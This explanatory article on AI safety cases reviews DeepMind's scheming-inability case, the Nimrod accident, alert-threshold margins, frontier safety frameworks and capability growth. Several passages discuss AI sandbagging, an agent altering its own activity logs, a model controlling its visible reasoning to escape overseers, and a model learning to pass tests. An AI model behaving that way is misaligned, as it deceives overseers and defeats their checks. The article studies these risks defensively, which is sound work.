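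Listing the conditions shows that the case depends on oversight as well as on the model's weaknesses. Ordinary oversight must stop anyone less stealthy, and DeepMind must oversee the model at least as closely as it oversees its staff. If the engineers grow used to the model's code and stop reading it line by line, the model needs less stealth to do damage, so the case may no longer hold even though the model is no stealthier than before. The case therefore combines an argument about inability with an assumed safeguard, and Barrett and colleagues list this mixture among the doubts they noticed early and would have pursued with more time.

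### The external review of April 2026

The review team had six members from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, for a total of about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no access to any supporting safety documents that DeepMind had not published.

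They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Bloomfield had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. It aims at "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. The developer must state why the evidence supports the claim at each step, and must either answer every defeater or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. The standard is demanding, and one of its inventors helped to apply it here. Barrett and colleagues attribute the gaps they found to the state of the field and not to DeepMind alone.

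The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then examined its scope and modelled the system in use as 11 components, including the person who sets the task, the software that links the language model's actions together, its memory, its tools and the monitors. DeepMind mainly tested one component, the language model itself.

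The scope was unclear because DeepMind did not define "internal deployment", which could mean deployment to its own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not define "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

### How a reviewer searches for defeaters

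A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. In the invented example of the chat assistant that scored 40, an amateur who succeeded with the assistant's help would rebut the claim that it cannot help amateurs. Careless elicitation would only undercut the score as evidence for that claim.

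A reviewer finds defeaters by asking how each claim could be false even if everything offered in support of it were accurate. Two members of the team each did this for one branch of DeepMind's argument, then criticised each other's work. They ended up with 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted in its paper. DeepMind had judged that the case would hold for the near future despite these ten, but had not estimated the resulting risk or explained why it was acceptable.

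Several of the new defeaters challenge the premise that severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth. A model with little situational awareness might find all the information it needs in its instructions. A model with little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or do harm openly if the people around it approved. The surrounding software can also combine steps that each look harmless, making the whole system stealthier than the model appears in a test. Barrett and colleagues recommend that DeepMind argue that the model has neither ability. That case would expire sooner, because it would fail once the model gained either ability, rather than only when it had both.

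The reviewers looked for historical defeaters of the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

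The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. DeepMind could also reply that neither event was severe as it uses the word. In another paper, it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold open. Without a definition of "severe" in the safety case, neither side can settle whether either event is a counterexample.

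Other defeaters concern the tests. A model might score badly because the testers failed to draw out its full abilities, or because it was sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). DeepMind had noted both possibilities. The reviewers added that the 11 tests of situational awareness measured only about three distinct things. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities as tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They did not publish numerical estimates because these would have been highly subjective.

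Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. In them, the team challenged DeepMind's reliance on test results, its reliance on human oversight, and the absence of any evidence about how the company manages its models. Here the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, because the writers of a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports their case. A counter-case does not show that harm will occur, and the review did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

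### The missing end date

Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had not justified a period of validity or explained what would make the case invalid. The only limit was an informal statement that the case should cover "immediate successors" within four months, which DeepMind did not tie to anything measurable. Counted from the paper's publication in May 2025, the four months ended in September 2025, seven months before the review appeared. Under DeepMind's general rule, a passed test also covers models developed before the next test, but the rule includes no conditions that would end the case early.

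The gap matters because situational awareness and the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful, as skill in biology does. Stealth draws on planning and creativity, and deception requires understanding what other people believe. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to explain why the case should stay valid even as the company works to improve the model.

They also pointed out that a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat the tests for stealth. This makes it harder to choose an observation that would show the claim had become false. A high score on a repeated test would show this for most abilities, but a stealth score might stay low because the model had learned to hide what it could do. The developer therefore needs at least one further observation that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as finding that an agent has altered the logs of its own activity.

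The review recommends that any AI safety case in use have, at a minimum, events that trigger a reassessment, a process for collecting operational data such as near misses, and explicit limits on the model versions, settings and capabilities it covers. Even a well-constructed case "degrades silently" without such upkeep, according to the review.

Part of this criticism depends on the purpose of the DeepMind paper. The reviewers could not tell whether it had supported a decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was exploratory research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. A research paper can reasonably leave out an owner and a full record of hazards. But the model's official description cited the safety case, so readers had some reason to think it was more than research. The reviewers want developers to state which decision a case supports, and they want the organisation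 to sign it instead of named researchers, since the organisation is responsible for the release. Each condition can still have a named owner.

### What established safety engineering would add

Feakins and co-authors Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, of the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries without enough of the practice behind it. In those industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases, by contrast, mostly justify releasing a finished model. The York group uses aircraft engines as an example. Engineers test how an engine copes with a bird strike, but the engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design.

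The group also questions AI researchers' argument that the use of safety cases in dangerous industries justifies using them for AI. If the AI field adopts the term without the methods those industries relied on, their experience is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

Some of the missing methods would help directly with validity conditions. A hazard log, which records the ways a system could cause harm and what the organisation is doing about each, could also hold the dated evidence for each condition and the observations that would falsify it. A risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Naming one makes it harder for a condition to fail without anyone having to act.

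The comparison with engines has limits. Traditional safety cases rely on detailed specifications and predictable behaviour, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains, but AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They can't rely on their design decisions as an engine maker can, so tests before release have to support more of the argument. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods will transfer poorly, and their example is an outline covering two hazards. But the York criticism is hard to answer on maintaining the case after release, because developers have more reason to do so if they keep discovering abilities after training.

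### The Nimrod and its thirty years of flying

A safety case can follow a named method and run to many pages without anyone checking its conditions. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel reached a hot pipe in the lower fuselage shortly after refuelling in the air. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

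The Nimrod did have a safety case. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced it to the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Military Aviation Authority's manual sets out several of its errors:

- The writers recorded that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning.
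- They relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire broke out. That part had no such system.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The review found 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and "a leak per fortnight" on operational aircraft by 2006.

Each of these was a validity condition that people who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The contractor's reports had also left 40 per cent of the hazards open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the fatal hazard was among them, and that officials signed off the case during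 a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

Haddon-Cave traced this carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As a result, writing the case became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", according to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The record was weaker evidence than it looked. The aircraft entered service in 1969 but did not get air-to-air refuelling until 1982, for the Falklands War, according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. Its early years were therefore no evidence about the overflow during refuelling that Haddon-Cave judged the most likely source of the fuel. The RAF also used the aircraft more heavily from the late 1990s, as it aged, and had already lost other Nimrods, one of them after a fire that could not be put out.

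The Nimrod safety case's conditions were already false when officials accepted it, so the case itself did not expire. But the confidence behind it was out of date, because it came from years when crews had used the aircraft differently. An AI company can make the same mistake if it relies on an assistant's year without a known disaster when the assistant gained new tools in the eleventh month. Most of that year is evidence about the system without those tools.

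Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving the people who operate and maintain the aircraft a major part in the work. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would stop assuming the system was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The military manual still uses the old name. His advice about operators is more useful for AI than the change of name. The engineers who connect a model to new tools should help write the list of conditions, because they will usually be the first to know when one has changed.

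### Five conditions for an imagined model

Suppose the company with the chat assistant applies the procedure to its biology safety case before adding web search, and decides that the case will expire on 30 June. All job titles, dates and figures here are invented.

| Condition | Evidence and date | Observation that would show it to be false | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all the tools its users have, the assistant scores below 60. | Score of 40, 2 March | Any test run with those tools, inside or outside the company, scores 60 or more. | Head of biology testing |
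| A model that scores below 60 cannot give an amateur significant help. | Judgement of outside experts, 20 February | In a supervised trial with a harmless task, amateurs using such a model succeed clearly more often than amateurs without it. | Biosecurity adviser |
| The test brings out what the assistant can do. | Extra training on similar questions raised the score only to 43, 9 March | Better prompting or training adds 10 points or more, or the model's written reasoning shows it giving wrong answers on purpose. | Head of elicitation |
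| Only customers on the chat page use the assistant, and it has no access to other systems. | Review of accounts and permissions, 12 March | A log shows another group of users, or the assistant holds a password or key to another system. | Head of security |
| The version in service is the version that the testers examined. | Version number in the test record, 2 March | The version number in service differs from the one in the test record. | Release manager |

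Some of these observations are easier to make than others. If the company runs its own model, a program can compare version numbers every hour. If the company builds on another firm's model, that firm may update it without notice, so the release manager will need a contract that requires a warning. A trial with amateurs is slow and expensive, so the experts' judgement may go unchecked until the case ends on 30 June.

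The condition about access can fail even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the sales team connects the assistant to a customer's purchasing system in May so that it can order laboratory supplies. The version number is the same, and the assistant would still score 40. But the experts chose 60 for an assistant that could only give advice, without considering one that could also buy materials. The case expires as soon as the sales team connects the assistant, and the head of security will find out only if the new key is logged and somebody reads the log.

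## Setting the threshold, the margin and the date of the next test

The imagined company gave its safety case an end date of 30 June, with a score of 40 and a limit of 60. It did not work out whether the 20-point margin would last that long. The margin and the test date depend on each other, because a company that tests less often gives its models more time to improve unobserved and so needs a larger margin.

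### Calculating the margin

Suppose a single number describes a model's ability and doubles at a steady pace. One such number is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The company sets an alert threshold below the danger level, the point at which the safety argument fails.

In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert threshold in one test, and the next test, three months later, sets off the alert. The company takes a month to study the results and decide what to do, then two more months to install safeguards. The model and its successors may improve throughout those six months, and they must still be below the danger level at the end.

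Dividing the six months by the doubling time gives the growth to allow for. The company also needs an allowance for weak elicitation, since the model may already have been better than its test result, and another for a sudden jump in ability:

Margin in doublings = (time between tests + time to decide + time to install safeguards) ÷ doubling time + elicitation allowance + jump allowance

With a doubling time of four months and one doubling for each allowance, the margin is 6 ÷ 4 + 1 + 1, or 3.5 doublings. Two to the power of 3.5 is about 11.3, so the alert threshold must be about one-eleventh of the danger level. If the danger level were carrying out cyberattacks that take an expert 40 hours, the company would have to react once its model could carry out attacks that take an expert about three and a half hours. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all its numbers are invented.

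| Assumption | Margin in doublings | Danger level divided by alert threshold | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.5 | 11 | 3.5 hours |
| Ability doubles every 3 months | 4 | 16 | 2.5 hours |
| Ability doubles every 7 months | 2.9 | 7 | 5.5 hours |
| The company tests every month | 3 | 8 | 5 hours |
| Growth stops as soon as a test sets off the alert | 2.75 | 7 | 6 hours |
| Elicitation may hide two doublings | 4.5 | 23 | 1.8 hours |

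If the doubling time falls from four months to three, the company can keep its old alert threshold only by cutting the six months to four and a half, which it could do by testing every six weeks instead of every three months. Even if it tested constantly and responded at once, it would still need the two doublings of allowance, which put the alert threshold at a quarter of the danger level.

A company that promises to stop development when a test sets off the alert can justify a smaller margin. The promise reduces the margin by three-quarters of a doubling here, but only if stopping development stops capabilities from growing. They may still grow if users keep finding better prompts and tools for a model the company has already released.

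The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists how reversible a deployment is among the factors that affect when to test. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers within months, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The margin for an open release therefore has to cover every improvement that users may make for as long as they keep the model.

### Applying it to a test score

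Using a single scale is a simplification, because a model's abilities do not all grow at the same pace. Scores on a 100-question test also cannot keep doubling, since a score of 60 cannot become 120. Adding the full allowances for weak elicitation and a sudden jump is cautious, because the two may not happen together. This margin is a ratio, like the one for pandemic restrictions, but two of its terms are mostly based on judgement.

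The same reasoning works with points. Suppose that recent versions of the company's chat assistant have gained four points a month. The end date of 30 June is about four months after the 2 March test, and deciding on and installing safeguards takes three more. Over those seven months the company should expect a gain of 28 points, but its margin is only 20. To have safeguards ready before the score reaches 60, it would have to retest in early May. Extra training had already raised the score from 40 to 43, which reduces the margin to 17 points and moves the retest to the second week of April.

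The estimate of four points a month may be wrong, and the assistant may improve in steps when the company releases a new version. But the calculation shows that the end date contradicts the company's own estimate of progress, which a list of conditions would not have shown.

### Compute and calendar intervals in the first frameworks

The earliest frontier safety frameworks set test intervals mainly by the computing power used in training. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure counts better training methods as additional computing power, so a more efficient method increases effective compute even if the hardware stays the same.

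Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than the fourfold interval between tests. A model that narrowly passed one test could grow fourfold before the next and still have a factor of 1.5 left, so training could continue during testing. Anthropic promised to pause training if safeguards were not ready, so the buffer did not need to cover the time to install them. If the company found after release that it had underestimated a model, it would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that, because of the buffer, it would not usually need to withdraw the model.

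A rule based on training compute does not account for improvements made after training. Anthropic therefore also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and tools. It also included some of the elicitation allowance in the definition of its next danger level, by counting a model as having reached that level if further work costing less than 1 per cent of its training cost could bring it there.

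Anthropic's October 2024 policy, its second, kept the fourfold step but allowed six months of such improvements to accumulate before requiring a new test. In the worked example, moving from three months to six adds three-quarters of a doubling, so the alert threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic now organises its assessments around published Risk Reports.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, uses the same fourfold and six-month intervals. Before each increase in scale, the developer must also produce a safety case stating how much more training it can do without reaching a danger level, and an outside organisation reviews that case. The developer must halt development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security is adequate.

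In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to set its warning tests so that a model would trigger them at least one full interval, by either measure, before reaching a danger level. If a model triggered the tests before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing.

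These multiples do not fit directly into the margin formula, because a fourfold increase in effective compute need not produce a fourfold increase in a dangerous ability. A compute interval also does not set a date. A company that trains faster than planned may reach a fourfold increase within weeks, while one that trains no new model may never reach it, even as its tools improve. Using both a compute interval and a calendar interval protects against both problems.

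### Whether a fourfold step is too wide

OpenAI's 2023 draft Preparedness Framework called for a test at least every time effective compute doubled. SaferAI, the non-profit that later took part in the review of DeepMind's safety case, welcomed this as safer than Anthropic's policy of testing at every fourfold increase. It cited research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and argued that something dangerous might emerge over a threefold increase or less.

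The evidence suggests but does not show that a fourfold step would miss such an ability. Because the rise was spread over a fivefold increase, a test partway through might well have detected it. SaferAI's case for a threefold step extrapolates from one ability, although this is reasonable for a company that wants to plan for surprises.

Testing more often also cannot replace a buffer. OpenAI planned to forecast dangerous abilities, but its draft had no clear equivalent of Anthropic's sixfold buffer. A company that tests at every doubling and reacts only when a model has reached the danger level finds out up to one doubling too late. With a buffer, it can find out in time if the ability grows gradually enough to set off the alert first. If an ability goes from absent to dangerous between two tests, the buffer doesn't help, and only more frequent testing shortens the time the danger goes unnoticed.

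SaferAI asked OpenAI how it would deal with improvements after training. SaferAI expected that, within a year of a model's release, users would have better elicitation methods than any the evaluators had tried. This supports an elicitation allowance that grows with the age of the test result.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, so that one test result can cover models that do not exist yet. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), if a model stays below the alert threshold for a level, the company can assume that no model developed before the next regular test will reach that level. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is more cautious and calls such models "unlikely" to reach it.

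The rule works only if ability grows by less than the gap between the two thresholds in one test interval. If the gap is twofold and tests are three months apart, the rule fails when ability doubles in less than three months. A fourfold gap would allow for a doubling time of just over six weeks, but only if the company sets aside no margin for weak elicitation or a jump in ability. If it sets aside one doubling for each, a fourfold gap leaves no room for growth between tests, and the company would need an eightfold gap to handle a doubling time of three months.

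The model card describes the model as "significantly below" the capability threshold. An outsider cannot calculate from that phrase alone how much growth the company is assuming. The calculation also covers only the time until the next test, so the company would need a larger gap, or a pause, to prepare safeguards after that test.

Google applied the rule to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tests of Gemini 2.0 had made the company confident that the new model was unlikely to reach any critical level, and it did not reach one in testing. But it did reach the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which meant that much of the margin in that field had gone within one generation of models. Google said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. When it updated the model in May 2025, it repeated some of the cyber tests and relied on the earlier results for the other dangers.

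The May 2025 card expressed confidence that, outside the cyber field, models developed before the next regular test were unlikely to reach critical levels. But that November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) disclosed that a later model from the same series, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, and concluded only after further analysis that it had not.

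The rule's prediction therefore held again, but the company needed extra analysis to establish that. A model should cross an alert threshold while it is still clearly below the critical level. Here the same model crossed the alert threshold and left doubt about whether it had reached the critical level, which suggests that the gap between the two was too small for the jump in capability between models or that the tests were too imprecise to measure it. Google DeepMind does treat a model as dangerous when it cannot rule the danger out, which protects against some of that imprecision.

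Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another if they have materially new abilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. This ties the test to the event most likely to change the result. It also means the alert threshold now has to be far enough below the critical level to cover the gain in capability before the next assessed model, however long that takes.

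The 2026 glossary describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels. This may be only a change of wording, since "earlier" could refer to time. If the gap has shrunk, it leaves room for less capability growth between assessments. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress makes its buffer inadequate.

The same framework added tracked capability levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that these differ from alert thresholds, which warn of a danger at higher capability levels. A model that reaches a tracked level already poses a lesser danger, so a company that wants safeguards ready by then needs a margin below that level too.

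### Smooth progress does not fix the calendar

The model card bases its rule on an assumption that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls approximate continuity. Under this assumption, general abilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

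The assumption that abilities rise smoothly with research effort does not imply that they rise smoothly over time. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, effort may grow so quickly that abilities leap within a few months. Testing at regular intervals therefore requires a further assumption about how fast the inputs to AI development are growing. A company could be right that abilities rise smoothly with effort and still run its quarterly test too late.

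Shah and colleagues review a simple economic model of this possibility. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, A grows according to

dA/dt = k × A^γ

where k is a constant. The exponent γ depends on how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress and how much harder new ideas become to find. If γ is 1, A doubles at a constant pace. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In computer chess, where the data are best, the estimated returns to research were slightly too low for this acceleration. In several other fields the median estimate was high enough, but the difference was not statistically significant.

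Suppose that γ is 1.2, that ability follows software efficiency, and that the first doubling takes four months. The following doublings take about 3.5, 3.0 and 2.6 months. Over the six months of the worked example, the acceleration adds less than a tenth of a doubling. But after 13 months, the next doubling takes only 2.3 months, and the formula gives an alert threshold about 24-fold below the danger level instead of 11-fold. A company can treat the doubling time as constant while it calculates one margin, but should estimate it again before calculating the next.

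The model leaves out the time and computing power that experiments need, so it may overstate the acceleration. But it also keeps the stock of computers fixed, which may make it understate the acceleration.

### Measured rates of growth

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known measurement of capability growth as a doubling time. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has skilled people do most of the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revision in January 2026, with more long tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months.

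With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the worked example needs a margin of 3.4 doublings, nearly the same as before. It would have needed 2.9 with a doubling time of seven months. A company that kept an alert threshold based on the seven-month figure would have it set about 1.5 times too high.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a method similar to METR's to a set of unusual machine-learning tasks and estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an uncertainty range of 3.8 to 5.8. That is roughly the rate METR found, but the horizons themselves differ. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 38 hours on the WeirdML tasks and about 12 hours on METR's. A company must therefore measure the alert threshold and the danger level on the same test, because a threshold taken from another test could be wrong by more than one doubling.

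Across the WeirdML range of doubling times, from 3.8 to 5.8 months, the margin falls from about twelvefold to about eightfold, a difference of little more than half a doubling. The elicitation and jump allowances are guesses in whole doublings, so better evidence about them would improve the margin more than a more precise growth rate would.

A particular ability may also grow faster than these rates. Suppose models' skill at choosing AI experiments doubles every three months, and the leading model is now twice as good at it as the best human experts. Six months earlier, the leading model was only half as good as them. In the six months the imagined company needs to test, decide and install safeguards, models would have gone from clearly worse than the best experts to clearly better.

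A company whose safety case relies on models being unable to automate research should use a doubling time of three months instead of four if it saw such growth in its own tests. The shorter doubling time gives the sixteenfold margin. The same figure need not apply to biology or deception. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one general score. It can show that progress has sped up, but its points are not doublings of any particular ability, so a company would still have to work out what a given number of points means for the specific danger.

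The METR measurements also have an upper limit. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. With an elevenfold margin, an alert threshold of 16 hours can cover dangers that begin at up to about 180 hours of expert work. But once a model has passed 16 hours, the test cannot reliably distinguish 20 hours from 180, so the company does not know how much of the margin remains.

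METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because reviewers must check whether the model succeeded by cheating. It does not evaluate every notable release. A company that relies on outside measurements should include any wait for them in the time it allows for its own decisions.

### Whether abilities jump

A doubling time describes average progress, but a safety case can fail because of one unusually large step. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which models performed at about the level of chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities behave like this, testing a model below that size gives no warning.

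Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If its chance of completing each step rises from 80 to 90 to 95 to 99 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises from 11 to 35 to 60 to 90 per cent. A researcher who looks only at completed tasks therefore sees a weak model become a strong one, even though its performance on each step improved gradually.

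The reply makes jumps easier to predict, but they can still be dangerous. If an attack also needs every step to work, a sharp rise in completed tasks is a real rise in danger. A company should therefore track the success rate for each step, which gives earlier warning, and set the danger level by the success rate for the whole task.

Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps in general ability are rare. When thousands of researchers work on a problem, they divide it into parts. If progress needs all the parts, the others soon limit what a breakthrough in one can achieve. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so it varies less than any one of them. The historical research they cite found several technologies that gained more than a century's worth of earlier progress at once, but these were uncommon. They also report that performance on narrow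 tasks almost never goes from chance to above 90 per cent in one step of scaling.

The paper expects some sudden improvements and treats them as tolerable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A sudden improvement in one ability may do little harm if a real attack also needs other abilities that have not improved. This is reassuring about most unexpected jumps in benchmark scores, but less so when the improved ability was the last one missing for a dangerous task. The paper also says that a radically different training method could produce a discontinuity, although it considers this unlikely.

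One step in the WeirdML results looks like such a change. Between June and September 2024, the leading horizon rose from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.2 hours for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. That is 1.7 doublings in three months, compared with about 0.6 on the long-run trend. It is also the only step in the table where the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models do not overlap. The excess of about 1.1 doublings is slightly more than the one doubling the worked example allows for a jump.

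The steps in 2025 and early 2026 were smaller. The largest, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Gemini 3 Pro in November, was an increase of 54 per cent, or 0.6 of a doubling. But these figures compare the leading models from all companies, and a single company's models may improve in larger steps. In the table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5 four months earlier. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the true steps could be considerably larger or smaller.

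Scores on narrower tests can change much more. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of 12 hard challenges in Google's broad cyber benchmark. In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in what the company called its key skills benchmark. If these were the same 12, as the matching number suggests, the test went from mostly unsolved to nearly all solved in about six months. On 13 newer challenges, Gemini 3 Pro completed none from start to finish. The same model therefore seems to have no margin left on one set of challenges and plenty on the other. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

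One doubling is therefore a defensible allowance for a jump under familiar training methods, though the o1-preview step would have exceeded it. A company can set a better allowance by checking its own records for the largest amount by which a new model exceeded the trend in the relevant ability. Those records are a weaker guide if the company is about to use a new training method, so it should then allow for a larger jump and test during training instead of waiting for the next scheduled date.

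## Noticing that the margin has gone

A safety margin and a test date both depend on a forecast of how fast a model will improve. That forecast can turn out to be wrong between tests, sometimes without a new training run to alert the developer. The developer therefore has to know where extra ability might come from and measure something that would reveal it.

### How ability rises under an unchanged case

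A developer can reuse one model's safety argument for its successor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company had released. In biology, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic tested the model before release and chose a wider safety margin for cyber, but it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the next model's system card, describes the card's update on alignment risk as a "delta", or change from the previous assessment. The risk comes from reusing an argument repeatedly, because a developer that compares each model only with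 the last one may miss the sum of several small increases, as happened with the changes to the 737 MAX.

Better tools and scaffolding can raise ability without any change to the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models more inference compute and two aids. One replaced the older part of a long session with the model's own summary, so it could keep working past its memory limit. The other let the model reconsider and resubmit its answer, which improved results on all five benchmarks where the team studied it. The team deliberately chose simple methods, so a determined user could probably get more. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' cybersecurity skills, researchers restarted agents that had failed a task and gave them lessons from the failed attempt. More of them then succeeded, which the researchers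 attribute to the lessons rather than the extra try.

More computation per task has a larger measured effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) increased the length of cyber task that leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. That is 2.8 doublings, whereas the worked example in the previous section allowed one doubling for weak elicitation and had a total margin of 3.5. A developer that had tested only at the lower limit would have lost most of its margin without knowing it. For models released over the past year, AISI also found that the trend in task length was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

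Computation also gets cheaper, so a criminal may later be able to afford a budget that only a government could afford when the model was released. Extra computation helps more in some fields than in others. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

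Outsiders may also discover abilities that the developer never measured. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its step-by-step reasoning, but people noticed this only later because the relevant benchmark did not exist when the model came out. The skill matters because overseers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The model presumably had the ability at release, so a safety case that assumed otherwise would have been wrong from the start rather than out of date.

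The last route is learning during deployment, in which the model's weights change as it serves users. There is no documented example from a leading model, and *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) says such learning had not reached frontier models at scale by January 2026. The essay imagines a coding assistant that learns about exploits from security researchers. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have honest reasons, so it refuses less often, without anyone attacking it or deciding to change it. The first update would break the rule in the imagined company's table of conditions that the version in service must match the tested version. Repeated testing would help, but the essay warns that a model that learns from being tested might learn to pass.

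### Indicators tied to claims

Aviation has long used safety performance indicators to catch gradual changes. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", in which staff relax one precaution after another to improve service and take the lack of accidents as proof that the changes were safe. Their indicators count events over a stated amount of use, for example no more than one sideways departure from the runway in a million taxi operations.

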